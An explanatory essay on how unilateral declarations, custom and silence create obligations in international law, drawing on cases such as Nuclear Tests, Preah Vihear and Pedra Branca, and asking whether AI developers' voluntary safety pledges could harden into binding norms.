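# How unilateral declarations and silence create norms, and whether AI developers' pledges can do the same

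## What declarations, custom and silence mean in international law

A unilateral declaration is a public statement by one state, made outside a treaty, about what it will or will not do. Some of these statements are legally binding. When France announced in 1974 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, held that the announcement bound France, although no other state had promised anything in return. A declaration can also affect the legal position of other states. Their governments may copy the declared conduct until it becomes a rule for everyone, or stay silent about a claim for so long that they can no longer contest it. Often a declaration creates only a nonbinding expectation about how governments should behave.

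Such statements matter more between states than inside one, because states have no common legislature. A lawyer who wants to find the English law on some point looks for an Act of Parliament and then for the judgments that interpret it. Shaw's *International Law* (2008) notes that nobody can do the same for the world, because no single body makes law for all states and no court has compulsory jurisdiction over all their disputes. Even a UN General Assembly resolution cannot by itself create a customary rule, according to the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies and develops international law. International law must therefore come from what states agree to, what they do and what they let others do.

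Lawyers looking for the sources of international law usually start with Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which lists what the court must apply: treaties; international custom, "as evidence of a general practice accepted as law"; and general principles of law. The judges also use judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars to help determine what the rules are. The list was drafted in 1920 for the court's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. Strictly, Article 38 applies only to the International Court of Justice, but every member of the United Nations is a party to the Statute, and Shaw sees no serious dispute that the list reflects the general view of where international law comes from.

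Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the standard list of sources of international law, does not include unilateral declarations. The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) base the binding force of these declarations on good faith. If a state publicly shows that it intends to bind itself, other states may rely on its word and require it to honour the commitment.

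### Custom and its two elements

Custom, or customary international law, is unwritten law that arises from a general practice of states that they accept as law. A rule of custom requires both the practice and the acceptance, and evidence of one does not automatically count as evidence of the other.

A customary rule requires a general practice. Practice includes what the organs of a state do, from a navy's orders to a supreme court's judgments, and what they say in diplomatic notes or before a parliament. Deliberate inaction can count too. Under the International Law Commission's commentaries on the 2018 conclusions, the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be unanimous or perfectly uniform. The Commission pays particular attention to "specially affected" states, those most involved in the activity. For example, one could not establish a rule about navigation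 near the shore without looking at the practice of coastal states and of the states whose flags the ships fly.

Custom also requires *opinio juris*, the acceptance of a practice as legally required or permitted, as opposed to convenient, polite or prudent. The Commission's example of practice without it is the red carpet, which governments roll out for visiting heads of state without believing that the law requires it. The Commission calls a legal conviction with no practice behind it "mere aspiration". The term would apply if every government declared that rich states have a legal duty to give a fixed share of their income to poor ones, but no rich state ever paid.

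Inaction is hard to interpret as evidence of custom, which matters for promises of restraint because they are promises not to act. Shaw points out that Britain does not attack France and Chad does not send people to the moon, but for quite different reasons. Britain recognises a rule against attacking its neighbour, while nobody would infer a rule against moon landings from Chad's record. The Permanent Court addressed this problem in the 1927 *Lotus* case, which followed a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. France argued that states in Turkey's position had habitually refrained from prosecuting foreign sailors in such cases. The court answered that this habit could support a custom only if those states had been conscious of a duty to abstain. A state's decision to give up a weapon it never wanted is therefore weak evidence of a legal rule. The International Law Commission considers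 practice better evidence when it places a heavy burden on a state or goes against its clear interests.

Lawyers disagree about how fast custom can form. Shaw accepts, with the jurist Bin Cheng, that "instant" custom is possible in a new field such as outer space, where no older rule conflicts with it. The Commission sets no minimum period but rejects instant custom, because a general practice needs at least some time to emerge. Shaw and the Commission also disagree about the role of power. Shaw cites the jurist Charles de Visscher, who compared custom to a path across vacant land that walkers gradually tread into a road, with the heavier ones leaving deeper prints. Shaw concludes that a rule needs the concurrence of the major powers in the field. The Commission denies that "specially affected" states are defined by their power. The two approaches will still mostly identify the same states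 where a few strong states carry on nearly all of an activity, as with nuclear testing.

A general rule binds even states that took no part in making it. The exception is the persistent objector, a state that opposed the rule while it was forming and has kept objecting since.

### Declarations, silence and protest

Declarations of restraint come in two common forms. A moratorium suspends a practice, and is usually revocable and often conditional on what others do. A renunciation gives up a practice or a weapon, and is meant to be permanent. Whether either is legally binding depends on the state's intention and how clearly it spoke, not on the label.

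A declaration cannot impose duties on other states without their consent, but they can consent without signing anything. Acquiescence is silence that counts as consent because the circumstances called for a reaction. The Lieber Institute's *A Matter of Principle(s)?*, an article on acquiescence in the law of war, says it arises when one party makes a claim, another knows of it, and the second party says nothing or responds inadequately. Kolb and Hêche, in *The Principle of Acquiescence in International Law*, classify it as a general principle of law, which places it under Article 38. They add that it does not depend on any expression of will. On that view, a government gains nothing by explaining years later that it had privately disagreed. It needed to protest, which means making a formal objection that stops others from reading its silence as consent.

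Estoppel bars a state from going back on a position that another party has relied on to its detriment. It often arises in the same disputes as acquiescence, which focuses on whether a silent state should have spoken. Estoppel focuses instead on the harm to a party that trusted the state's position, whether the state expressed it through words or silence. Silence need not favour the claimant. *State Silence as Acceptance* (2024), an article in the British Yearbook of International Law, includes opposition among the possible meanings of silence.

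Silence can also help create custom. According to the International Law Commission, states' failure to react to a practice over time can be evidence of *opinio juris* if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The same silence can therefore support an argument that one state has conceded a point to another, and a broader argument that states in general regard a practice as lawful.

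Much conduct between states rests on informal norms rather than law. These are shared expectations that states or other actors enforce through criticism, reputation or retaliation. Some are unwritten, and others are written commitments without binding force, which lawyers call soft law. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a trade-off in soft law, in which states keep more control and can adjust the arrangement as they learn, but are under less pressure to comply.

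### One announcement and four possible outcomes

Vestria, an imaginary coastal state with a large tanker fleet, has always let its ships wash out their chemical tanks on the high seas, and no treaty covers the practice. Its president announces on television that from 1 January no Vestrian ship will do this. Four different things can follow, and discussions of "norms" often fail to distinguish them.

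The announcement may bind Vestria, but it would not bind other states, whose tankers could go on washing their tanks. The evidence that Vestria is bound lies mostly in the announcement and its setting. A head of state has authority to commit the state, the statement was public, and its fixed date and the words "no Vestrian ship" make it clear and specific. Had the president said that Vestria hoped to phase out the practice as conditions allowed, a court would probably find no obligation, because the International Law Commission reads doubtful declarations narrowly. A neighbour's reply that it takes note of the undertaking and will plan its fisheries accordingly would strengthen the case. If bound, Vestria could not revoke its promise arbitrarily.

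A state that stays silent may become bound towards Vestria, but Vestria's promise about its own ships could never have this effect, because it gives other states nothing to object to. Suppose the president goes further and declares that no ship of any flag may wash its tanks within 100 miles of the Vestrian coast. This is a claim against other states, and neighbouring Calder, whose tankers use the route, has good reason to respond. Vestria sends Calder a diplomatic note, Vestrian patrols turn back several Calderan ships, and for ten years Calder's foreign ministry neither objects nor asks for an explanation. Vestria could now argue that Calder has acquiesced, citing the note, the patrol logs and the lack of any protest in the correspondence. It might still lose, because the Commission holds that a state takes on duties from another's declaration only to the extent that it clearly accepted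 it, and a judge would have to find ten years of silence clear enough. Even if Vestria won, Calder would owe the duty to Vestria, but a third state that had never sent a tanker that way would owe nothing.

A general customary rule would require far more. Most of the states with tanker fleets and exposed coasts would have to stop washing tanks at sea, and they would have to treat stopping as a legal duty. Ships' logs and national statutes could show the practice. Evidence of the sense of legal duty, or *opinio juris*, would include official statements that international law forbids tank washing, protests that call a foreign discharge unlawful, and court judgments that agree. A violation would do little damage if the government denied the discharge or claimed an exception that the rule allows, because either excuse would confirm the rule. But if governments explained that their fleets had stopped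 because cleaning in port had become cheaper, even a uniform practice would not create a rule. Nor would it if states had stopped solely because they had signed a treaty on the subject.

Alternatively, the fleets may largely stop, and only an informal expectation forms. Many governments make announcements like Vestria's, with each calling its policy voluntary or reserving the right to change it. When one fleet resumes the practice, ministers call it irresponsible and newspapers publicise the slick, but nobody alleges a breach of law or demands reparation. The fleets' conduct can look exactly as it would under a customary rule. The best evidence of the difference is whether critics call a lapse bad behaviour or illegal.

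One announcement may lead to several of these results at different times. Vestria's promise could bind it from the first day, while others merely expect restraint from one another. A customary rule could follow decades later or never.

### Why the question has come up for AI companies

AI developers have made promises that look much like Vestria's. A developer pledge is a public voluntary commitment by one of these companies, for example to test its models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. These pledges matter partly because there is little binding international law on AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts one binding instrument among the international texts it surveys and treats the rest as soft law, including the safety commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member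 states adopted in 2021, is not binding. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that the Recommendation is addressed to governments, not technology companies, though it does offer companies ethical guidance. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call voluntary commitments central to international AI governance.

Some people expect AI developers' pledges to harden, which means to progress from voluntary commitments to expected standards to enforceable rules. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that practices that prove workable become industry best practice, which legislators can then write into regulation or claimants can invoke in negligence suits. This process seems similar to the way custom develops in international law.

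Developers' pledges have only a limited legal likeness to states' declarations, because companies are not states. The International Law Commission describes the capacity to take on international obligations by declaration as belonging to states. A firm that says nothing about a rival's pledge does not acquiesce on behalf of any government. The Commission also says that the conduct of transnational corporations neither creates nor expresses custom. Nobody could take a developer to the International Court of Justice over a broken promise, since only states may be parties there. A developer's pledge can directly produce an informal norm, but it can contribute to custom only through governments. The Commission says private conduct may matter to custom only to the extent that states have endorsed it or reacted to it.

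## When a declaration binds the state that made it

The two leading cases on binding declarations concern French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Between 1966 and 1972, France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in every year but one. Most of the tests took place at Mururoa atoll, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia complained that radioactive fallout was landing on its territory. France replied that the amounts were negligible and that its tests broke no rule of international law.

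On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each brought a case against France in the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), Australia asked the Court to declare that further atmospheric tests there would be inconsistent with international law, and to order France to hold no more of them. In *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France)*, New Zealand asked for a declaration that tests causing fallout violated its rights. France answered that the Court manifestly had no jurisdiction, and it filed no pleadings and attended no hearings. In June 1973 the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory while Australia's case was pending. France still held one series of tests that July and August and another between June and September 1974.

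### What France said in 1974

Shortly before the 1974 test series, French officials began to talk about ending atmospheric testing. On 8 June the President's office announced in a communiqué that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions once that summer's tests were over. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". Australia's Attorney-General told the Court on 4 July that the President's communiqué was not a "firm, explicit and binding undertaking".

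More statements followed after the hearings closed. On 25 July the President told a press conference that he had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In August the Defence Minister said on television that the government had done its best to ensure this. In September the Foreign Minister told the UN General Assembly that French technology now allowed the programme to continue underground, and that France had taken steps to begin doing so the following year. The Australian Attorney-General objected again, this time in the Senate. He said that an assertion that tests were moving underground was different from an assurance that no more would take place in the atmosphere. On 11 October the Defence Minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. Reporters pointed out that he had left out the embassy's earlier qualification, and he acknowledged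 this.

The Court read all of this together. It gave most weight to the President's statement of 25 July and the Defence Minister's of 11 October, and concluded from them that France had dropped whatever reservation "in the normal course of events" might have implied. The International Law Commission later observed that a state can commit itself through a series of statements even if none would have bound it alone.

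The Court reasoned that a state's declaration becomes a legal undertaking if the state intends to be bound by it. Provided that the state gives the undertaking publicly, no other state has to offer anything in exchange, accept it or even reply, because such a requirement would contradict the unilateral character of the act. The Court derived the binding force from good faith, which also underlies the rule that states must keep their treaties. France had addressed the whole world about the tests at issue in the lawsuit, and had to assume that other governments might rely on what it said. France had never conceded that international law required it to stop testing, but this made no difference to the Court because the obligation came from France's promise and not from any earlier rule.

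The Court found that France had to stop, and ended the case without deciding whether atmospheric testing was lawful. It reasoned that Australia's real aim had always been to stop the tests, and that a declaration of illegality would only have been a means to that end. Australia's Attorney-General had said that the country would welcome a French assurance. The judges held, by nine votes to six, that the claim no longer had any object. They added that Australia could ask them to reexamine the situation if the basis of the judgment were affected, even though France had meanwhile withdrawn from the treaty Australia had relied on for the Court's jurisdiction.

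New Zealand tried to use the equivalent passage of the judgment in its own case in 1995, when France announced a series of underground tests. The Court rejected the request because France's 1974 promise covered only atmospheric tests.

### Did France mean to bind itself?

The most direct criticism came from one of the dissenting judges. De Castro (1974), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro*, accepted that France seriously intended to stop nuclear testing and that the judges were right to take notice of its statements. But a government that describes its plans may only be informing the public, or making a promise that binds it only morally. De Castro found nothing to show that France wished to take on an obligation with the force of a treaty, apparently owed to the whole world, that would hold even if its national defence one day required new tests. He thought France's attitude indicated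 instead that it regarded nuclear testing as a political matter within its own jurisdiction.

France's earlier diplomacy supports him. Rubin (1977), in *The International Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations*, recalls that after Egypt issued a declaration on the running of the Suez Canal, a French delegate told the UN Security Council in 1957 that it was only a unilateral act, which Egypt could amend or annul in the same way as it had issued it. The remark suggests that French officials had reason to think they could announce a policy without losing the right to change it. It does not settle what the French President meant, because it was seventeen years old by 1974 and was made to criticise Egypt. Rubin also points out that three judges in the majority withheld their support from the reasoning, so only six of the fifteen judges supported the paragraphs that lawyers now quote.

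Other dissenters complained that the majority had rewritten the claim. In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues pointed out that New Zealand had unequivocally asked for a ruling that the tests were illegal, and a French promise about the future could not provide one. The applicants also never had the chance to argue in court that the French statements had not ended the dispute.

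Defenders of the judgment have mostly praised its usefulness. McWhinney (1977), in *Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations*, a letter replying to Rubin, argued that the Court had found a pragmatic way out of a case that was harming it. He quoted a judge in the majority who feared that continuing the case would set off "a general flight" from the Court's jurisdiction. He also noted that the Court had invoked the same principle in 1976, in a dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean seabed, this time by twelve votes to one. The later vote is a good answer to Rubin's head count, but it doesn't meet de Castro's objection, because the Court could have misapplied even a sound and convenient rule to France.

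Franck (1975) has a better reply to de Castro in *Word Made Law*. He agreed that intention must be the test, but he would not look for it only in the speaker's mind. The law presumes that people intend the natural consequences of their acts, and he thought a head of state should likewise answer for the natural consequences of his words. It should be enough that other states with an interest at stake could reasonably take the statement as a commitment. On this approach, the President's press conference counts heavily against France, even if his advisers privately believed they were free to change course.

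Franck's approach can treat too much as binding, though. He thought the United States had bound itself when President Nixon assured President Thieu of South Vietnam that it would "react vigorously" to a new North Vietnamese offensive. A South Vietnamese official could reasonably have expected some response, but those words could cover anything from a bombing campaign to a strongly worded protest.

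### The Commission's test

The International Law Commission adopted the Court's rule almost word for word in its Guiding Principles of 2006, and added conditions that would exclude a promise as vague as Nixon's. The Principles cover formal declarations that a state makes in order to take on an obligation. Any state can make one, orally or in writing, and can address it to the whole world, to one state or to some other body. In a 1988 speech, the King of Jordan gave up his country's claims to the West Bank, addressing Israel, the Palestine Liberation Organization and the world in general at once.

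The first test under the Principles is whether the state spoke publicly and showed a will to be bound. Publicity is mainly evidence of that will. The Commission treats the public nature of Jordan's speech and Egypt's Suez declaration as an important sign that both governments meant to commit themselves. A private note to one other government can also create an obligation, but only between the two states.

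The speaker must also have authority to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it by virtue of office, and other representatives may have it within their own fields. A commitment made in breach of domestic law may still bind the state internationally. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note recognising its sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. The note was later held void under Colombian law because the minister had lacked the power to make such a commitment, but Colombia did not dispute that it was valid internationally.

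A declaration's terms must be clear and specific, and if their scope is in doubt, the Commission reads them narrowly. It looks first at the text, then at the context and circumstances. It calls for particular caution when a declaration has no specific addressee, as is usual for a moratorium announced to the world.

Finally, other states' reactions help to show whether a declaration is binding. They count as evidence rather than acceptance, because the 1974 judgment does not require other states to accept a declaration. Other governments took note of Egypt's commitments on the Suez Canal, which strengthened the case that the commitments were binding. Uruguay, by contrast, refused vaccines that Cuba had declared it would donate. A declaration that passes on all these points is still void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the prohibition of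 genocide.

### Statements that failed

In 1975 the President of Mali told a news agency that his government would comply with an African mediation commission's findings on its disputed border with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, even if the commission decided that the frontier ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso later argued in the *Frontier Dispute* case that Mali had bound itself in advance by this statement. In 1986 a chamber of the International Court of Justice held that the statement created no obligation, even though a head of state had made it in public and in definite enough terms.

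The chamber distinguished Mali's position from that of France. France had wanted to reassure the whole world, and could hardly have done so except by a unilateral statement. Mali was dealing with one neighbour, and if the two governments had wanted the commission's findings to be binding on both, they could have signed an agreement saying so. They had not, and the chamber saw no reason to treat a remark in an interview as a substitute. A public promise can therefore be weaker evidence of an intention to be bound when the parties could have concluded a treaty but did not.

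A 2005 statement by Rwanda's justice minister did not bind Rwanda, mainly because of its wording. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that kept the International Court of Justice from hearing disputes under it. In March 2005 the minister told the UN Commission on Human Rights that Rwanda would shortly withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was suing Rwanda in the *Armed Activities* case, argued that her statement had removed the barrier to the Court's jurisdiction. In 2006 the Court accepted that a justice minister might be able to bind her state on matters within her field. But she had not mentioned the Genocide Convention, "shortly" set no date, and she was describing Rwanda's human rights policy in general terms. The Court found that she had at most stated an intention.

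The security assurances of 1995 are harder to classify, and no court has ruled on whether they are binding. That April, the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four of the five made an exception for an attack that such a state carried out together with a nuclear-armed ally. Foreign ministers made the declarations for Russia and the United States, so those two did not lack authority. The states without nuclear weapons doubted that the assurances were binding, and the Commission remarks that the statements' content supports their doubts.

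The unilateral form of the assurances is also evidence that they are not binding, but it is ambiguous without the text and circumstances. In a United Nations draft report on the Commission's work, its special rapporteur explained that a state usually acts unilaterally when it cannot or does not wish to negotiate a treaty, and gave the nuclear powers' assurances as his example. A government that avoids a treaty may be reluctant to accept a legal duty in any form. However, Egypt also chose a declaration over a treaty for its commitments on the Suez Canal, and it intended to bind itself.

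### The Ihlen Declaration

Before 1974 the strongest precedent for treating a statement as binding concerned a conversation in 1919. Denmark wanted other governments to recognise its sovereignty over the whole of Greenland, and Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that the Norwegian government "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question". Norway later claimed part of eastern Greenland. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Norway was bound by Ihlen's reply, which he had given on behalf of his government on a matter within his responsibility.

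Lawyers still dispute whether the Ihlen Declaration was a unilateral promise. Denmark had told Norway that it would not object to Norwegian sovereignty over Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago. Franck thought the judges were influenced by the link between the two assurances, and by the projects Denmark had gone on to carry out in Greenland in reliance on Ihlen's word. Rubin also read the case as one about negotiations between two governments. The Commission calls the declaration's unilateral character controversial. If the sceptics are right, the declaration was closer to an informal bargain. The idea that a promise to the world binds without anything in return would then get little support from it and rest almost entirely on the judgments of 1974.

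### Expectation is not enough

In the preamble to the Guiding Principles, the Commission admitted that it is often hard to tell whether a state is bound because of the intention it expressed or because of the expectations it raised. The International Court of Justice had to separate the two in 2018, in *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)*. Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879. For decades afterwards, Chilean presidents, ministers and diplomats said they were willing to discuss giving Bolivia a way back to the sea. Bolivia asked the Court to hold that Chile now had a legal duty to negotiate sovereign access.

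Bolivia argued that Chile's statements were unilateral promises, but the Court found that they expressed a willingness to negotiate, not an undertaking to do so. The Court also rejected Bolivia's estoppel argument, because Bolivia had not shown that it had changed its position to its detriment in reliance on Chile. Bolivia further argued that Chile's conduct over many years had created a legitimate expectation that the Court should protect. Arbitrators use that concept when foreign investors sue governments under treaties that promise fair treatment, but the Court said it does not follow that general international law contains a principle by which a legitimate expectation creates an obligation. It rejected Bolivia's claim by twelve votes to three.

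The ruling limits Franck's argument. Listeners' reasonable understanding of a declaration is still good evidence of what the state intended, and listeners who relied on the declaration to their detriment may be able to plead estoppel. But a government cannot establish a legal duty by showing only that everyone had come to expect certain conduct. The broader claim that states become bound once enough others count on their restraint is therefore wrong as a statement of law, though it may describe diplomacy accurately. A government that disappoints those expectations may still have broken an informal norm.

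### Taking a promise back

The French promise contained no clause on withdrawal. The Court said that France had not reserved an "arbitrary power of reconsideration", but didn't explain what a non-arbitrary one would look like. Franck immediately saw a difficulty, because in Anglo-American contract law the maker of a promise given for nothing in return can usually withdraw it until somebody relies on it. Australia and New Zealand had not relied on France's promise, and went on arguing that its statements were inconclusive. If the promise still bound France, it seemed that a state could never take back its word, even before anyone had acted on it.

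Writers at the time disagreed about whether a state could withdraw a declaration. Rubin lists several who thought a state could cancel one declaration with another without breaching good faith. The Belgian jurist Erik Suy held that only a change in the essential conditions could release the state, although Rubin notes that Suy cited no state practice for that view.

Principle 10 falls between them. It forbids arbitrary revocation and lists three considerations for judging whether a revocation is arbitrary, though the Commission says there may be others. One is the declaration's own terms. A government that promises restraint until a certain date, or only while its rivals do the same, breaks no promise by resuming once the date passes or a rival moves first. Another is how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, especially if revocation would harm them as a result. A promise can therefore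 bind without reliance, but reliance matters a good deal when a state wants to withdraw the promise, which resolves most of Franck's difficulty.

A fundamental change of circumstances may also justify revocation, but only within the strict limits that apply to treaties. The circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do. Hungary relied on this ground to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, although communism had since fallen and the project had lost much of its economic appeal. A new government with different priorities would find it at least as hard to revoke a clear unilateral promise on this ground.

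### Changing two words

Suppose the foreign minister of Vestria, the imaginary coastal state, tells the UN General Assembly, "Vestria will conduct no seabed mining before 1 January 2040." Like the Vestrian president's promise about tank washing, this is a clear public statement from someone entitled to commit the state. No treaty on the subject is being negotiated, and the minister is addressing every state, so a unilateral declaration is a natural way to commit her country. Neighbouring Calder welcomes the promise and plans its fisheries around it. A court would probably hold that Vestria had bound itself.

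It would still read the promise narrowly. Taking samples from the seabed is not obviously mining, so Vestria could probably go on surveying. It is also uncertain whether "Vestria" includes a private company that mines under a Vestrian licence. A government that wanted to rule this out should have said that it would neither mine nor license mining.

The minister could instead replace "will conduct" with "currently plans" and say, "Vestria currently plans no seabed mining before 1 January 2040." The speaker, the audience and the date would be the same, but she would be describing a policy without promising to keep it, and "currently" would warn her listeners that it may change. Calder may be just as confident that there will be no mining and invest just as much in its fisheries, but under *Bolivia v. Chile* its expectation creates no obligation. If Calder argued estoppel, Vestria could object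 that it never told Calder it could count on the policy lasting.

A later statement could reverse the result again. The next day, a reporter might ask the minister whether "currently" meant that Vestria might start mining sooner. If she answered that there would be no mining before 2040 whatever happened, a court could read the two statements together, as the judges did with the French Defence Minister's reply in October 1974.

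Vestria's first version would also limit its ability to change course. From 1 January 2040 it could mine freely, because the promise would have expired. If it wanted to start in 2035 because metal prices had doubled, it would have a weak case, since metal prices often change and Calder would have spent years building up a fishery in reliance on the minister's promise.

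## When silence counts as acceptance

Governments ignore most of what other governments say and do, and their silence usually has no legal effect. The International Court of Justice (1962) stated the exception in the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case with a Latin maxim that roughly means that those who stay silent seem to consent if they should have spoken and could have.

Under Conclusion 10(3) of the International Law Commission's (2018) conclusions on custom, a state's silence can be evidence of *opinio juris* if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The Commission's commentary explains that a state is in a position to react only if it knew of the practice, or must have known, and had enough time and ability to respond. A reaction is called for if, for example, the practice affects the silent state's own rights or interests, usually for the worse.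 The Commission wrote this test for custom, but courts ask much the same questions when one state claims that another has acquiesced.

### What Britain must have known

The coast of northern Norway is broken by fjords and fringed with islands and rocks. In 1935 Norway reserved the fishing there for its own nationals and measured the reserved zone from straight lines joining the outermost points of land. One line was 38.6 nautical miles long. Britain, whose trawlers worked the area, challenged the lines in the *Fisheries* case. Norway answered that it had drawn such lines under decrees of 1869 and 1889 and that no foreign government had opposed them.

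Britain said it had not known of the Norwegian system. The International Court of Justice (1951) held that Britain could not have been ignorant of the decrees, without looking for proof that a British official had read them. Britain was a North Sea state with a large interest in the fisheries, and a maritime power that had traditionally defended the freedom of the seas. France had asked Norway to explain the 1869 decree almost as soon as it was issued. Norway later refused to join the North Sea fisheries convention of 1882, partly because it disagreed with the convention's limit on the length of lines across bays, and Britain tried to change Norway's mind.

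The judges counted more than sixty years of British silence before Britain formally protested in July 1933. Britain and Norway had quarrelled in 1911 after an incident involving a ship called the *Lord Roberts*, but that did not count as a protest against the straight lines because the quarrel was about the width of Norway's waters and its sovereignty over one fjord.

Britain had a pressing reason to complain for less than the full sixty years. According to the Court, British trawlers first appeared off Norway between 1906 and 1908, so the lines had done British fishermen little harm for nearly four decades before then. The Court also did not rely on silence alone, because it had already found that straight lines suited such a coast and were consistent with international law. It then added that Britain's long abstention would "in any case" have allowed Norway to enforce them. *Judgment of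 18 December 1951*, the Court's official summary, gives the votes as ten to two for Norway's method and eight to four for the lines themselves.

### States with too few lawyers

A rule that presumes states know about every public claim favours governments with large foreign ministries. Portugal raised this objection in the Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal committee, arguing that weak states cannot monitor and answer every claim. Other governments made similar points in written comments on the International Law Commission's draft conclusions, which the UN published as *Identification of customary international law* (2018). The Czech Republic listed lack of capacity among the non-legal reasons for silence, and even the United States mentioned limited government resources.

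Under the Commission's qualifications, a state's inaction is not evidence that it regards a practice as lawful if it could not have been expected to know of the practice or has not yet had a reasonable time to respond. The commentary also requires "sufficient time and ability to act".

This protects a government that never heard of a claim better than one that heard of it but had too few lawyers to respond. The word "ability" could cover the second government, but the Commission gives no example of a state excused for being short of staff. In the *Temple* case, the Court rejected a related excuse. Thailand said that only minor officials had seen the map at the center of the dispute. The Court found that untrue, and said that a government that left such maps to minor officials would have done so at its own risk.

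### The map of Preah Vihear

In 1904, Siam (now Thailand) and France, which then ruled Cambodia, agreed that part of the border between Siam and Cambodia should follow a watershed. Siam had no mapmakers for the work and asked French officers to do it. Their map put the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, although Thailand argued that the true watershed put it in Siam. The joint boundary commission had stopped meeting before the map appeared and never approved it. The International Court of Justice accepted that the map was not binding when it was made.

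In 1908, France sent Siam fifty sets of the new frontier maps, which purported to show the results of a survey Siam had requested. The sheet for this area clearly showed the temple in Cambodia. Siam did not object, and its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French minister in Bangkok and asked for fifteen more copies of each map to send to provincial governors. The Court held that if Siam disagreed with the maps, it had to react within a reasonable period.

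Thailand had several later chances to object. Its own survey in 1934–35 suggested that the map line departed from the watershed. Yet in 1937 it signed a treaty with France that confirmed the existing frontiers, and its survey department printed a map with the temple in Cambodia. In 1947 Thailand brought complaints about several places on the frontier to a conciliation commission in Washington, but none about Preah Vihear, and it did not question the map until 1958.

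Thailand argued that it had no need to protest because it had held the temple all along. The judges rejected this and concluded that Thailand had accepted the line "even if she believed it incorrect". They awarded the temple to Cambodia by nine votes to three, as the Bangkok Post recalled in *Temple ruling shocks Thailand*.

*Temple* is often cited as the case in which a state lost territory by saying nothing. Thailand also acted in ways that suggested it accepted the map, such as requesting extra copies and printing its own. A state that had received the map and done nothing would have had a better defence, though perhaps not a good enough one, since the judges said that silence would have been enough to show acceptance.

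The dispute over Pedra Branca, a small island with a lighthouse at the eastern end of the Singapore Strait, again involved both silence and conduct. Malaysia's claim came from the Sultanate of Johor, which originally owned the island. In 1953 a senior Johor official told Singapore in writing that Johor did not claim ownership. Over the following decades Singapore investigated shipwrecks nearby, controlled Malaysian officials' visits to the island and flew its marine ensign over the lighthouse. Malaysia made Singapore take down the same ensign at a lighthouse on Pulau Pisang, but did not demand this on Pedra Branca.

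In 2008 the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that sovereignty over the island of Pedra Branca had passed to Singapore. In a passage that the International Law Commission quotes, the Court remarked that "silence may also speak", but only if the other state's conduct calls for a response. Flying a flag on another state's island is conduct of that kind. The judges still required strong proof, because they thought a state should not lose territory unless the conduct of both sides left no doubt that sovereignty had passed.

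When a state promises to restrain its own conduct, as Vestria did with its tankers, other states have nothing they need to respond to, so their silence is not evidence that they accept the same duty. Similarly, AI developers don't accept their rivals' pledges by signing nothing.

### How long is long enough

Neither the Commission nor the Court has set how many years of silence count as acceptance. Britain was silent for more than sixty years, Thailand for about fifty, and Malaysia and its predecessors for a little under thirty after the Johor letter.

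In the *Gulf of Maine* case of 1984, a silence was too short to count as acceptance. Canada and the United States asked a chamber of the International Court of Justice to draw their maritime boundary across the gulf, including Georges Bank, a rich fishing ground. From 1964 Canada had issued permits to look for oil and gas on its side of a median line across the bank. American officials knew about the permits, and in 1965 one at the Bureau of Land Management corresponded with his Canadian counterparts about them without objecting to the line. The United States did not clearly object until November 1969, and Canada argued that the United States had by then acquiesced in the line.

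The chamber defined acquiescence as tacit recognition, shown by one state's conduct, which the other state may interpret as consent, and found none here. The official in 1965 was dealing with a technical matter within his own field and had no authority to settle the boundary. The chamber thought that the United States had been somewhat imprudent to say nothing when Canada issued the first permits, but that such a brief silence could not have the legal consequences Canada wanted.

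The length of a silence is only part of the explanation. In *Temple* the foreign and interior ministers had seen the map, whereas Canada was relying on a mid-level official. France had also presented its map as the result of an agreed survey, while an exploration permit is a less direct way to tell a neighbour where the boundary runs. A clear claim put to a foreign minister probably needs an answer sooner than one a government must infer from another country's licensing records.

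### Silence towards one state and silence towards all

In each of these disputes, a court had to decide whether one government could hold another to its silence. Silence can also be evidence of customary international law. In that case, the International Law Commission expects lawyers to look for acceptance of the practice as law both among the states that follow it and among those in a position to react to it. Not every state has to accept it, but the acceptance must be broad and representative, with little or no objection.

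In the *Fisheries* case, the Court relied on Britain's particular interest and long silence to enforce Norway's lines against Britain. It also relied on the "general toleration" of foreign states, which it thought made the Norwegian system enforceable against all states and showed that governments did not consider it unlawful. Lawyers later drew a similar inference from the muted reaction to the Truman Proclamation of 1945, in which the United States claimed the resources of the seabed off its coasts.

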